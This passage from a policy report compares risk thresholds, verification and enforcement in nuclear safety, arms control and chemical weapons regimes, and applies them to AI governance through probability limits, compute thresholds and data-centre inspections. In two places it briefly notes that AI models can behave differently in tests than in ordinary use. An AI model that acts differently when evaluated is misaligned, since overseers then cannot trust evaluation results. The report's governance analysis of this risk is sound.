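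In 1988 HSE suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. In 1992 it replaced this with a limit for each plant, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing companies were likely to propose stations one at a time. A limit per plant is easier to enforce because each owner is responsible for one figure, but the total risk grows with each plant added, even if every plant meets the limit.

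*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty national regulators and technical bodies. Britain still uses two levels of risk: one that new facilities should at least meet, and a lower one below which the regulator will generally not spend its time seeking improvements. For the risk of death to someone outside a site, the levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 100 people, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

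### American goals that are not requirements

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 pushed American officials to say how safe a reactor should be. A presidential commission asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety philosophy, and the NRC's advisory committee drafted numerical goals in 1980. The NRC tried out a later version for two years and adopted its final policy in August 1986.

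The policy sets two qualitative goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. The NRC uses two numerical targets to judge whether plants meet these goals. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

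An American's yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000. For prompt deaths, the NRC takes 0.1 per cent of that risk, or 5 in 10 million, and applies it to an average person within a mile of the plant. For cancer, the usual figure is 2 in a million for people within ten miles.

Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also needed a measure tied more directly to the reactor. Its 1983 trial policy had included a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a large part of a reactor's core would melt. The final policy left it out. In 1990 the commissioners restored it as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark", but they said the calculations were still too uncertain to make such figures licensing requirements.

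According to the NRC's own history, a plant normally shows that it is safe enough by obeying detailed regulations. Officials use the safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough, and whether a proposed improvement to existing plants would make a substantial difference. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), a comparison of industries for the International Center for Future Generations, instead says that the NRC requires operators to show they are below 1 in 10,000.

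The NRC had less success with a limit on large releases of radioactivity. In 1986 it proposed a maximum probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year without defining "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any version would be far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. They gave up and used two simpler measures: the 1 in 10,000 benchmark for core damage and a limit of 1 in 10 on the chance that the containment building would then fail. Together these imply a serious release no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

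The American goals also cover only deaths. The NRC debated including lost land and property but set no goal for either. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes, but it would look modest by that standard because radiation killed very few people, if any.

### The core damage targets and the accident record

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the IAEA's director general asked a group of experts, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, for principles that every country could share. The group recommended that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and once in 100,000 at future ones, according to *Whither Safety* (2009), a set of lecture notes on reactor safety. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to break down. It does not always harm the public, because the containment building may keep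 the radioactive material inside.

A small probability for one reactor becomes a substantial one for the world. With about 440 power reactors, the calculation is:

1. 440 reactors × 1 in 10,000 a year = 0.044 core damage accidents a year.
2. 1 ÷ 0.044 = one accident about every 23 years.
3. At the stricter target of 1 in 100,000, the interval would be about 227 years.

These are averages. Even if every reactor exactly met the target for existing plants, the chance of at least one accident in any ten years would be about 36 per cent.

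The severe accidents usually listed are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Reactor-years are a fairer measure of their frequency than calendar years because there were fewer reactors at first. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) gives a world total of about 8,700 reactor-years by 1999. Another 440 a year since then brings the total to roughly 20,600. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, one would expect about two accidents in that time.

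Three accidents instead of two could easily be bad luck, since the chance of three or more would be about one in three if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. By the usual statistical test, the record fits any rate between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 33,000. It does not fit the stricter target of 1 in 100,000, at which the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 800. This is not evidence against new plants, because most of the experience comes from reactors that were not designed to meet that target.

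The result also depends on which events are counted and how. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged reactors gives five, or about one in 4,100 reactor-years. Including smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as the two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate further. But engineers changed many plants after each major accident, so a rate that includes the 1970s may overstate today's risk.

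The record therefore provides a rough check on the safety of the whole industry, but almost none on that of a single plant. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of core damage has a 99.4 per cent chance of running for 60 years without any. A reactor with ten times that risk still has about a 94 per cent chance, so its owner could easily mistake it for a safe one.

The causes of the three accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff disabled several safety systems to run a test. HSE admitted in 1992 that there were too few cases of such misunderstandings to predict how often they would happen, but it judged that human factors and other gaps in the calculations would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the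 plant off from the electricity grid. A wave about 14 metres high then hit the site, whose owner had prepared for about 6 metres, and the flood disabled most of the backup generators. Even if a plant's risk calculation is correct for every accident it includes, it will understate the total risk if it leaves one out.

### How far the numbers are international

The expert group's targets are not binding. According to its 1999 report, the text is not an IAEA safety standard, the agency did not ask member states for comments on it, and the agency's board did not adopt it. Even the official standards are mostly advisory. In the foreword, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, wrote that each state "bears full responsibility for the safety of its nuclear facilities".

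*Whither Safety* nevertheless describes the targets as a minimum requirement for most national regulators. But the survey by Gordon and colleagues shows that while many countries use the same two figures, some treat them as limits and others only as objectives. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure.

| Country | Core damage, existing plants | Core damage, new plants | Status |
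|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | No separate figure | Objective |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | No separate figure | Objective |
| China | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Objectives |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Limits |
| France | No figure; owners must narrow the gap with new plants | 1 in 100,000 | Limit for new plants |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | Limits |
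| Germany | None | None | None |

The same figure can also mean different things. The French limit for new plants covers human error, equipment failure and natural hazards but not sabotage. France also has an objective of 1 in a million for these plants, which excludes hazards such as earthquakes. Some countries define a large release by an amount of radioactive caesium, and others by whether people would have to move away for a long time. Most figures apply to a single reactor, although Fukushima showed that neighbouring reactors can fail together.

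The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, contains no numerical limit. It requires each member to have a regulator, license its plants, review their safety and answer other members' questions about its reports. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. Owners of existing plants would have had to pursue the same aim when looking for improvements.

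Governments met in Vienna in February 2015 to consider the Swiss amendment. The United States and several other countries opposed it, and the meeting instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration repeats much of the amendment's aim but has no legal force, and it asks for improvements to old plants only where they are "reasonably practicable". The European Union had put a similar aim into binding law in 2014. None of the three texts set a numerical limit on the probability of disaster.

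Nuclear regulators therefore share a method and a rough scale, but no binding limit. The experts' advice may have helped the figures spread. It may also have reflected a view that many regulators already held, since the NRC had tried the figure of 1 in 10,000 in 1983, five years before the experts first published their principles. The figures spread without a treaty, while an attempt to make a much vaguer aim binding worldwide failed.

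### Whether AI could have a probability limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, not to decide directly whether a company may release a model. If risk estimates became more reliable, the limits could guide release decisions more directly.

American reactor regulation has a similar structure. The NRC starts with a goal for public health, uses core damage as a more practical benchmark and checks plants against engineering rules. These levels are much more closely linked for reactors than for AI. An engineer can estimate how much a second pump would reduce the chance of core damage, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how much an AI model's higher score on a biology test raises the chance of an attack.

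Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. They find that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check. AI companies mostly set their own conditions and promise loosely defined responses, without continuous outside inspection. Laws in the European Union and California have since narrowed this gap but do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

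Their most useful finding for AI is that numerical thresholds matter less in Britain than the safety case, a document in which the operator must list the hazards and argue that further precautions would cost too much for the benefit. An AI regulator could demand such a document now, even without an agreed numerical limit. But a safety case is only as good as the people who review it, and without a limit they would have to decide each time how much remaining risk to allow.

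The main objection to a numerical limit is that AI lacks the failure data needed to set one. Jackson and colleagues argue that the methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can list how a system may fail. A general-purpose AI model works in settings its developer did not foresee, can make mistakes that look like correct answers, and reaches decisions in ways that people cannot easily follow. European guidance for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is.

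This objection is serious, but the probability of a disaster can be estimated before one has happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* did this before any of the three famous accidents, using information about the smaller failures that might combine to cause one. AI developers can measure some steps in the same way, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, or how much a model helps a beginner with a laboratory task. They have much less evidence about how many people will attempt an attack, or whether a model will behave in use as it did in tests. Their data also go out of date quickly, because they replace their models within months, whereas a reactor pump may stay in service for decades.

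Some researchers have adapted the nuclear method to these conditions. Jackson and colleagues describe a version by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that places each risk in a band instead of giving it a single probability, and records the assumptions behind the choice. Similarly, HSE could not say how often operators' misunderstandings would happen, but it could say which of two plants had better defences against them.

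The Canadian rule of 1978 would be useful for AI too. A developer might claim that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests fails one time in 1,000, that a separate filter also fails one time in 1,000, and that a dangerous answer therefore gets through one time in a million. If the same trick defeats both, the true figure is closer to one in 1,000. A regulator could limit the reliability a developer may claim for each safeguard until outsiders have tried to break them together.

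AI regulators would also face HSE's problem of adding up risks. If developers released 50 models in a year and each had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 200. Regulators would therefore have to tighten the limit for each model as the number of models grew, or set a limit for the whole industry and find a way to divide it.

A very strict limit might not help if nobody can show that a developer meets it. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, a British writer, Bowen, argued in 1975 that after a disaster at an industrial plant with a tiny calculated risk, people could not easily tell whether they had been unlucky or the calculation had been wrong. Bowen preferred a less extreme limit that the owner could demonstrate with high confidence. For AI, that would mean choosing a figure that testers could find evidence against, even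 if one in a million sounded more reassuring.

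## Checking the line and acting when it is crossed

A limit has little effect unless somebody measures whether people keep to it and acts when they don't. Police in England commonly take no action until a camera records a driver at 10 per cent plus 2 miles an hour over the speed limit, which is 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone. The margin allows for small errors in the speedometer and the camera, and a driver who exceeds it knows roughly what penalty to expect. Governments that check one another's weapons need a similar margin, but they often have to measure from a distance, and no court can force a powerful state to accept a penalty.

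### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited each country's underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismologists outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, but the highest interfered least with American weapons design.

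Seismologists estimated the size of a nuclear test by averaging the strength of its earliest waves at stations around the world, then converting the result into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits waves well, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. American scientists had known about this effect since the 1960s, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

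Officials described the overall uncertainty as a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this meant that 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

The 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, and the US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above it. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported because it did not want to miss a real violation. Soviet tests near the limit therefore tended to look like violations, and between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

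Hafemeister (2005), a physicist who handled nuclear testing for the State Department in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably cheated. President Reagan sided with those that thought it had. Defence officials also told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could really have been 300. This was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering at 150 or below, and an equal chance of registering above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both registering within the legal limit was less than 1 in 1,600.

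The treaty contained a partial remedy. Once it was in force, each country would give the other geological data and the true size of two past tests at each distinct testing area. But senators hesitated to approve the treaty because the measurements were uncertain, and without ratification the countries did not have to exchange the data that would have reduced the uncertainty.

The two governments found a way round this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, according to a US government statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The Reagan administration's preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast it did so,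 to within a factor of about 1.3. In Nevada this method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 kilotons for the same test, based on readings from distant seismic stations. The State Department announced that the test conformed to the treaty.

American seismologists measured the Semipalatinsk test themselves at the Soviet site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1990) reported in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that on-site measurements, better geological knowledge and new analysis had lowered the yield estimates for past and current Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major violation. It could not rule out a few slight ones, but saw no clear military reason for them. In 1990 the U.S. administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

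Before the joint tests, Evernden and Marsh (1987) had already argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that a failure to account for geology had led to false claims of cheating. The tests mattered mainly because they persuaded officials to accept the correction.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that added two trigger thresholds below the ban:

- For a test above 35 kilotons, the other country could inspect the site.
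- For a test above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the explosion there.
- Tests above 150 kilotons remained illegal.

To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would now have to make it look smaller than 35 kilotons instead of 150. The Senate committee thought this would take a huge underground cavity, years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

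A limit needs a margin larger than the error in measuring compliance. Even if measurements are uncertain by only a factor of 1.3, a permitted test of 150 kilotons could give any reading from about 115 to 195. For such tests, a government that protested every reading above 150 would wrongly accuse its rival about half the time. The negotiators had allowed for this by excusing one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Governments can also reduce the error by combining independent methods. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that if each method is uncertain by a factor of 2, combining two reduces the uncertainty to 1.6 and combining three to 1.5.

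They blame the long quarrel on a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether the United States could verify test limits also opposed further limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had its own seismic project in the Soviet Union, so he was not neutral. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described the same motive in 1988, writing that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for checking a complete ban and because debating it used up time.

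### Iran's enrichment limits

Iran's nuclear limits were easier to measure. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted new limits in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for sanctions relief. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. At that level of enrichment, this is about a tenth of a significant quantity, the IAEA's planning figure for one bomb. The deal also limited Iran's enrichment machines, so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

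The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

| Date | Iran's step past the 2015 limits |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kilograms, then 3.67 per cent |
| January 2021 | Begins enriching to 20 per cent |
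| April 2021 | Begins enriching to 60 per cent |
| June 2025 | Holds about 441 kilograms of uranium at up to 60 per cent |

The last figure is equivalent to about ten significant quantities:

1. 441 kilograms × 0.60 = 265 kilograms of uranium-235.
2. 265 ÷ 25 kilograms = 10.6 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because since 2019 it had not properly explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 per cent was not the basis for the finding. It exceeded the 2015 limits but did not in itself break the NPT. The board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

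The twelve-day campaign spared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had only recently declared but destroyed or badly damaged the country's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the strikes, the IAEA could state the size of Iran's uranium stockpile almost to the kilogram. The agency can no longer check how much of the uranium survives because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

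Britain, France and Germany then used the 2015 deal's "snapback" clause. If any one of them complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could block continued sanctions relief but not the return of sanctions. The three governments complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

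Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that attacks again hit nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal. The draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Dilution alone would not bring Iran back within the limits of the 2015 deal. Mixing 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent with natural uranium to reach 3.67 per cent would produce about 8.8 tonnes, more than forty times the amount allowed.

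The head of the IAEA expected the preliminary deal to bring inspectors back, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Two days later, webindia123 relayed a report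 that the talks were stuck over the stockpile (*Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

Until the strikes of June 2025, other governments had ample warning of each step Iran took past the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. But the bargain that gave Iran a reason to respect those limits failed because the United States withdrew while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The strikes set back Iran's enrichment but left other countries knowing much less about it.

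### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that Syria's government would cross a "red line" if it began moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. He said this would change his calculations about military action, but did not specify how many weapons would cross the line or what the penalty would be. In June 2013 American officials concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising the rebels more aid.

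On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, killing hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American estimate. Obama prepared air strikes but then asked for approval from Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014, removing the declared stockpile more safely than air strikes could have.

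But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people. Syria also used chlorine as a weapon. Inspectors had no reason to remove the chlorine, because it is an unscheduled chemical that Syria could lawfully keep to treat drinking water.

Establishing who had used chemical weapons in Syria was harder than confirming their use. OPCW investigators confirmed repeated chlorine attacks in 2014 but had no authority to name the attacker. A joint team with the United Nations received that authority in 2015 and blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation name attackers itself. Its new team later blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine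 attack on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people.

The penalties were late and uneven. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airfield after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and joined Britain and France in bombing three sites after the Douma attack. Western governments imposed their own sanctions. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting and other rights in April 2021, seven years after the first confirmed chlorine attacks. Wasil and colleagues attribute the lack of a resolution to Syria's defiance, Russian vetoes and the OPCW's weak enforcement powers. The government that carried out the attacks fell in December 2024 because it lost a civil war, and its successors admitted inspectors.

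The norm against chemical weapons survived as law but did not reliably protect Syrians. Syria and Russia denied the attacks rather than claiming a right to carry them out, which suggests that they still thought admitting them would do them harm. But Syria kept using chemical weapons for years after promising to give them up. Other cases have been harder to settle. The United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council. But the OPCW said in 2024 that the evidence was "insufficiently substantiated", and Wasil and colleagues found that it had opened no official inspection.

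### From a finding to a penalty

The OPCW's founders modelled it on the IAEA, and both organisations depend on the UN Security Council to impose severe penalties. They differ mainly in the steps before such penalties.

| Step | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a site that nobody declared | Special inspection; North Korea refused one in 1993 | Challenge inspection; members may not refuse |
| Decide that a state broke the rules | Board of 35 states | Council of 41 states, then a conference of all members |
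| Impose a penalty of its own | Withdraw technical help or suspend membership rights | Suspend rights or recommend that members impose sanctions |
| Seek a stronger penalty | Report to the Security Council | Refer the case to the Security Council |

Challenge inspections give the OPCW the stronger right of entry on paper. Once a member requests one, the council has 12 hours to block it. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. It can negotiate which rooms they enter and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours. They may stay for up to 84 hours.

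No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has good reasons to hesitate. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the owner used the 108 hours to clean up, the accused can claim that the inspectors cleared the site. Wasil and colleagues list the power to conduct these inspections among those that "played crucial roles" in making treaties effective. The threat may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much because members have never used the power. In Syria, investigators relied on other authority, including a Security Council resolution.

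Routine visits are easier to sustain because they don't imply that anyone is under suspicion. A government that has admitted inspectors every year has no reason to take offence at another visit, whereas a first challenge inspection would be a diplomatic crisis. Negotiators who want an emergency right to enter AI facilities could therefore have members use it regularly, for instance by requiring every member to host one short-notice visit a year.

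### Who would inspect AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor the national regulators overseeing AI companies and later try out inspections of data centres. Rivals could instead inspect each other, as under the American-Soviet treaty. This may suit the United States and China better at first, since each would trust its own measurements more than an agency's, and both could veto Security Council action on the agency's findings. An agency would be more useful to countries that cannot afford their own inspectors. Outside evaluators have already worked with companies' internal data, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026, but the companies decide what to show them.

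*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to check compliance and groups them by how much cooperation they need. Some need no cooperation, such as studying satellite images for large data centres. Others require the country's permission, such as visits to those data centres. The rest depend on rules for hardware, such as requiring chips to report their location. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect outside observation to show roughly what a country is investing in chips and electricity, but not to show reliably what the chips are computing.

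Most proposals therefore require some access, which puts secrets at risk. The Senate committee worried in 1990 that Soviet inspectors would spy on American weapons programmes, so the treaty's rules let the United States escort them everywhere and search their baggage. A carelessly managed visit to an AI company could do more damage, because a visitor who copied one set of files might leave with the whole model.

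*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors identified nuclear missiles without learning other details about them. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Belfield describes a similar idea for data centres, in which an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

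Harack and colleagues propose attaching special-purpose monitoring hardware to data centres and building a "mutually verified data center" whose equipment both sides trust. Its computers could check confidential material without exposing it. They judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, which would mean 2030 if work had begun when the report appeared in July 2025. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training across many small sites and that better algorithms quickly make each chip more useful.

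Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that visits to data centres by human inspectors can often replace technical tools that are not ready. This is plausible for counting chips or checking them for tampering, but inspections expose more secrets than automatic checks would.

Fujimoto and Benz raise the more basic objection that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, while nobody has an equivalent way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is a strong objection to limits on what a model can do, partly because models can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. It is weaker against limits on computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

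### Where to set the margin

An AI limit would need a margin like the one for nuclear tests. Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and inspectors can estimate a run's size to within a factor of two. A legal run at the limit could then look like anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The governments could copy the proportions of the 1990 rules:

- Above 2.3 × 10^25 operations, inspectors may visit.
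- Above 3.3 × 10^25, they may measure the run on site.
- Between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, an estimate leads to a joint investigation.
- Above 2 × 10^26, they presume a breach unless the developer can explain the reading.

A developer planning a large illegal run would then have to hide most of it to avoid a visit. Inspectors could also combine estimates from electricity use, chip counts and the developer's records. If the three estimates were independent and each uncertain by a factor of two, combining them would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. This calculation assumes that the errors are random, so it fails if the developer has falsified the records.

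Researchers are beginning to take the harm of false accusations into account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which adapts an IAEA framework and draws on 18 expert interviews, compares possible checks by their rate of false alarms as well as by effectiveness, secrecy, security, speed and cost. The accusations of the 1980s show why false alarms matter, because a cautious choice by one scientific panel helped to damage relations for over a decade.

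### What penalty could follow

Security Council sanctions, the usual route, are of little use against the leading AI powers because the United States and China can each veto them, as Russia did to protect Syria. Belfield proposes instead to deny advanced chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas every item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has at least six manufacturers. Denying chips could put heavy pressure on countries that import them, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which controls much of the supply, and would work less well against China as Chinese factories improved.

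Finke (2026) discusses a stronger penalty in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Countries would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop a rival's development by withholding its key. Finke expects that, without such a system, the great powers' main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations. Shared keys would make the quality of the evidence even more important. If the United States had held a comparable power in the 1980s, it might have shut down the Soviet nuclear test programme because it had misjudged the geology of the test site. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring a joint measurement before any country withheld a key.

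Some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any country that bids for AI dominance, a form of deterrence that Fujimoto and Benz compare to the threat of nuclear retaliation. Iran's case is a reason to be wary of relying on such deterrence. Bombing can destroy buildings, but it also gives the target a reason to expel inspectors, and copies of an AI model could survive in places unknown outside the country.

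A version of snapback would be less dangerous. Countries that joined an AI agreement could receive benefits such as chips or access to advanced models, and lose them 30 days after a formal complaint unless the members voted to continue them. No single government could use a veto to protect a violator. But a quick penalty may not restore compliance. UN sanctions on Iran came back within a month, and more than a year later inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites.

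## Revising a threshold as the technology changes

A threshold that is sensible today may be wrong in five years, because chemists invent new poisons and AI developers train more capable models. Depending on the regime, revising it can require anything from a board decision to a new round of ratification by dozens of governments.

| Threshold | Who can change it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI thresholds | The company's board | Five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 |
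| The IAEA's significant quantity | The agency, if its member states agree | No change since 1977 |
| The chemical treaty's schedules | The members, by a simplified procedure | About 20 months from proposal to legal force |
| The text of a nuclear security treaty | The members, who must then ratify the change | Nearly 11 years |

### The first change to the chemical schedules

To amend the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have to hold a special conference at which nobody votes against the change. Every member that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a shorter route for the lists of chemicals:

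1. A member sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who assesses it within 60 days.
2. The executive council recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation stands if no member objects within another 90 days. If one does, the next conference of all members decides.
4. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the director-general announces it, without ratification.

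The process can therefore take as little as a year, but nobody used it for the treaty's first two decades. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War, and it was not on the schedules. The general purpose criterion already made its use illegal, as Chemistry World pointed out, but listing the Novichoks would give the OPCW the right to monitor who held them.

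The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia responded with its own list, which included a different family of nerve agents, the carbamates. Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes months of wrangling before the members accepted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) records that they could not agree on the OPCW's budget that day. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

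Governments that were accusing each other of serious crimes still updated a shared list, which counts in the procedure's favour. But the procedure accounts for only the last 20 months of the delay. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, had described the Novichok programme publicly in the 1990s, and no member proposed listing the agents until somebody used one. Governments may have preferred not to draw attention to them.

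### Why the nuclear values have not moved

The IAEA's significant quantities are formally easier to change because they are not written into any treaty, but they have remained in use despite decades of criticism from weapons physicists.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has not lowered its significant quantity values partly because lower values would require more inspections, and member states held its regular budget to about zero growth after inflation from the mid-1980s until 2003. Politics is another reason, because the countries that would receive most of the extra inspections, such as Japan, also help fund the agency and sit on its board. A lower value would also embarrass the agency. If a significant quantity of plutonium were 1 kilogram instead of 8, as some critics want, the annual uncertainty in a large reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts would rise from 5 to 10 significant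 quantities to between 40 and 80, and the agency would struggle to keep giving assurances that none had been diverted.

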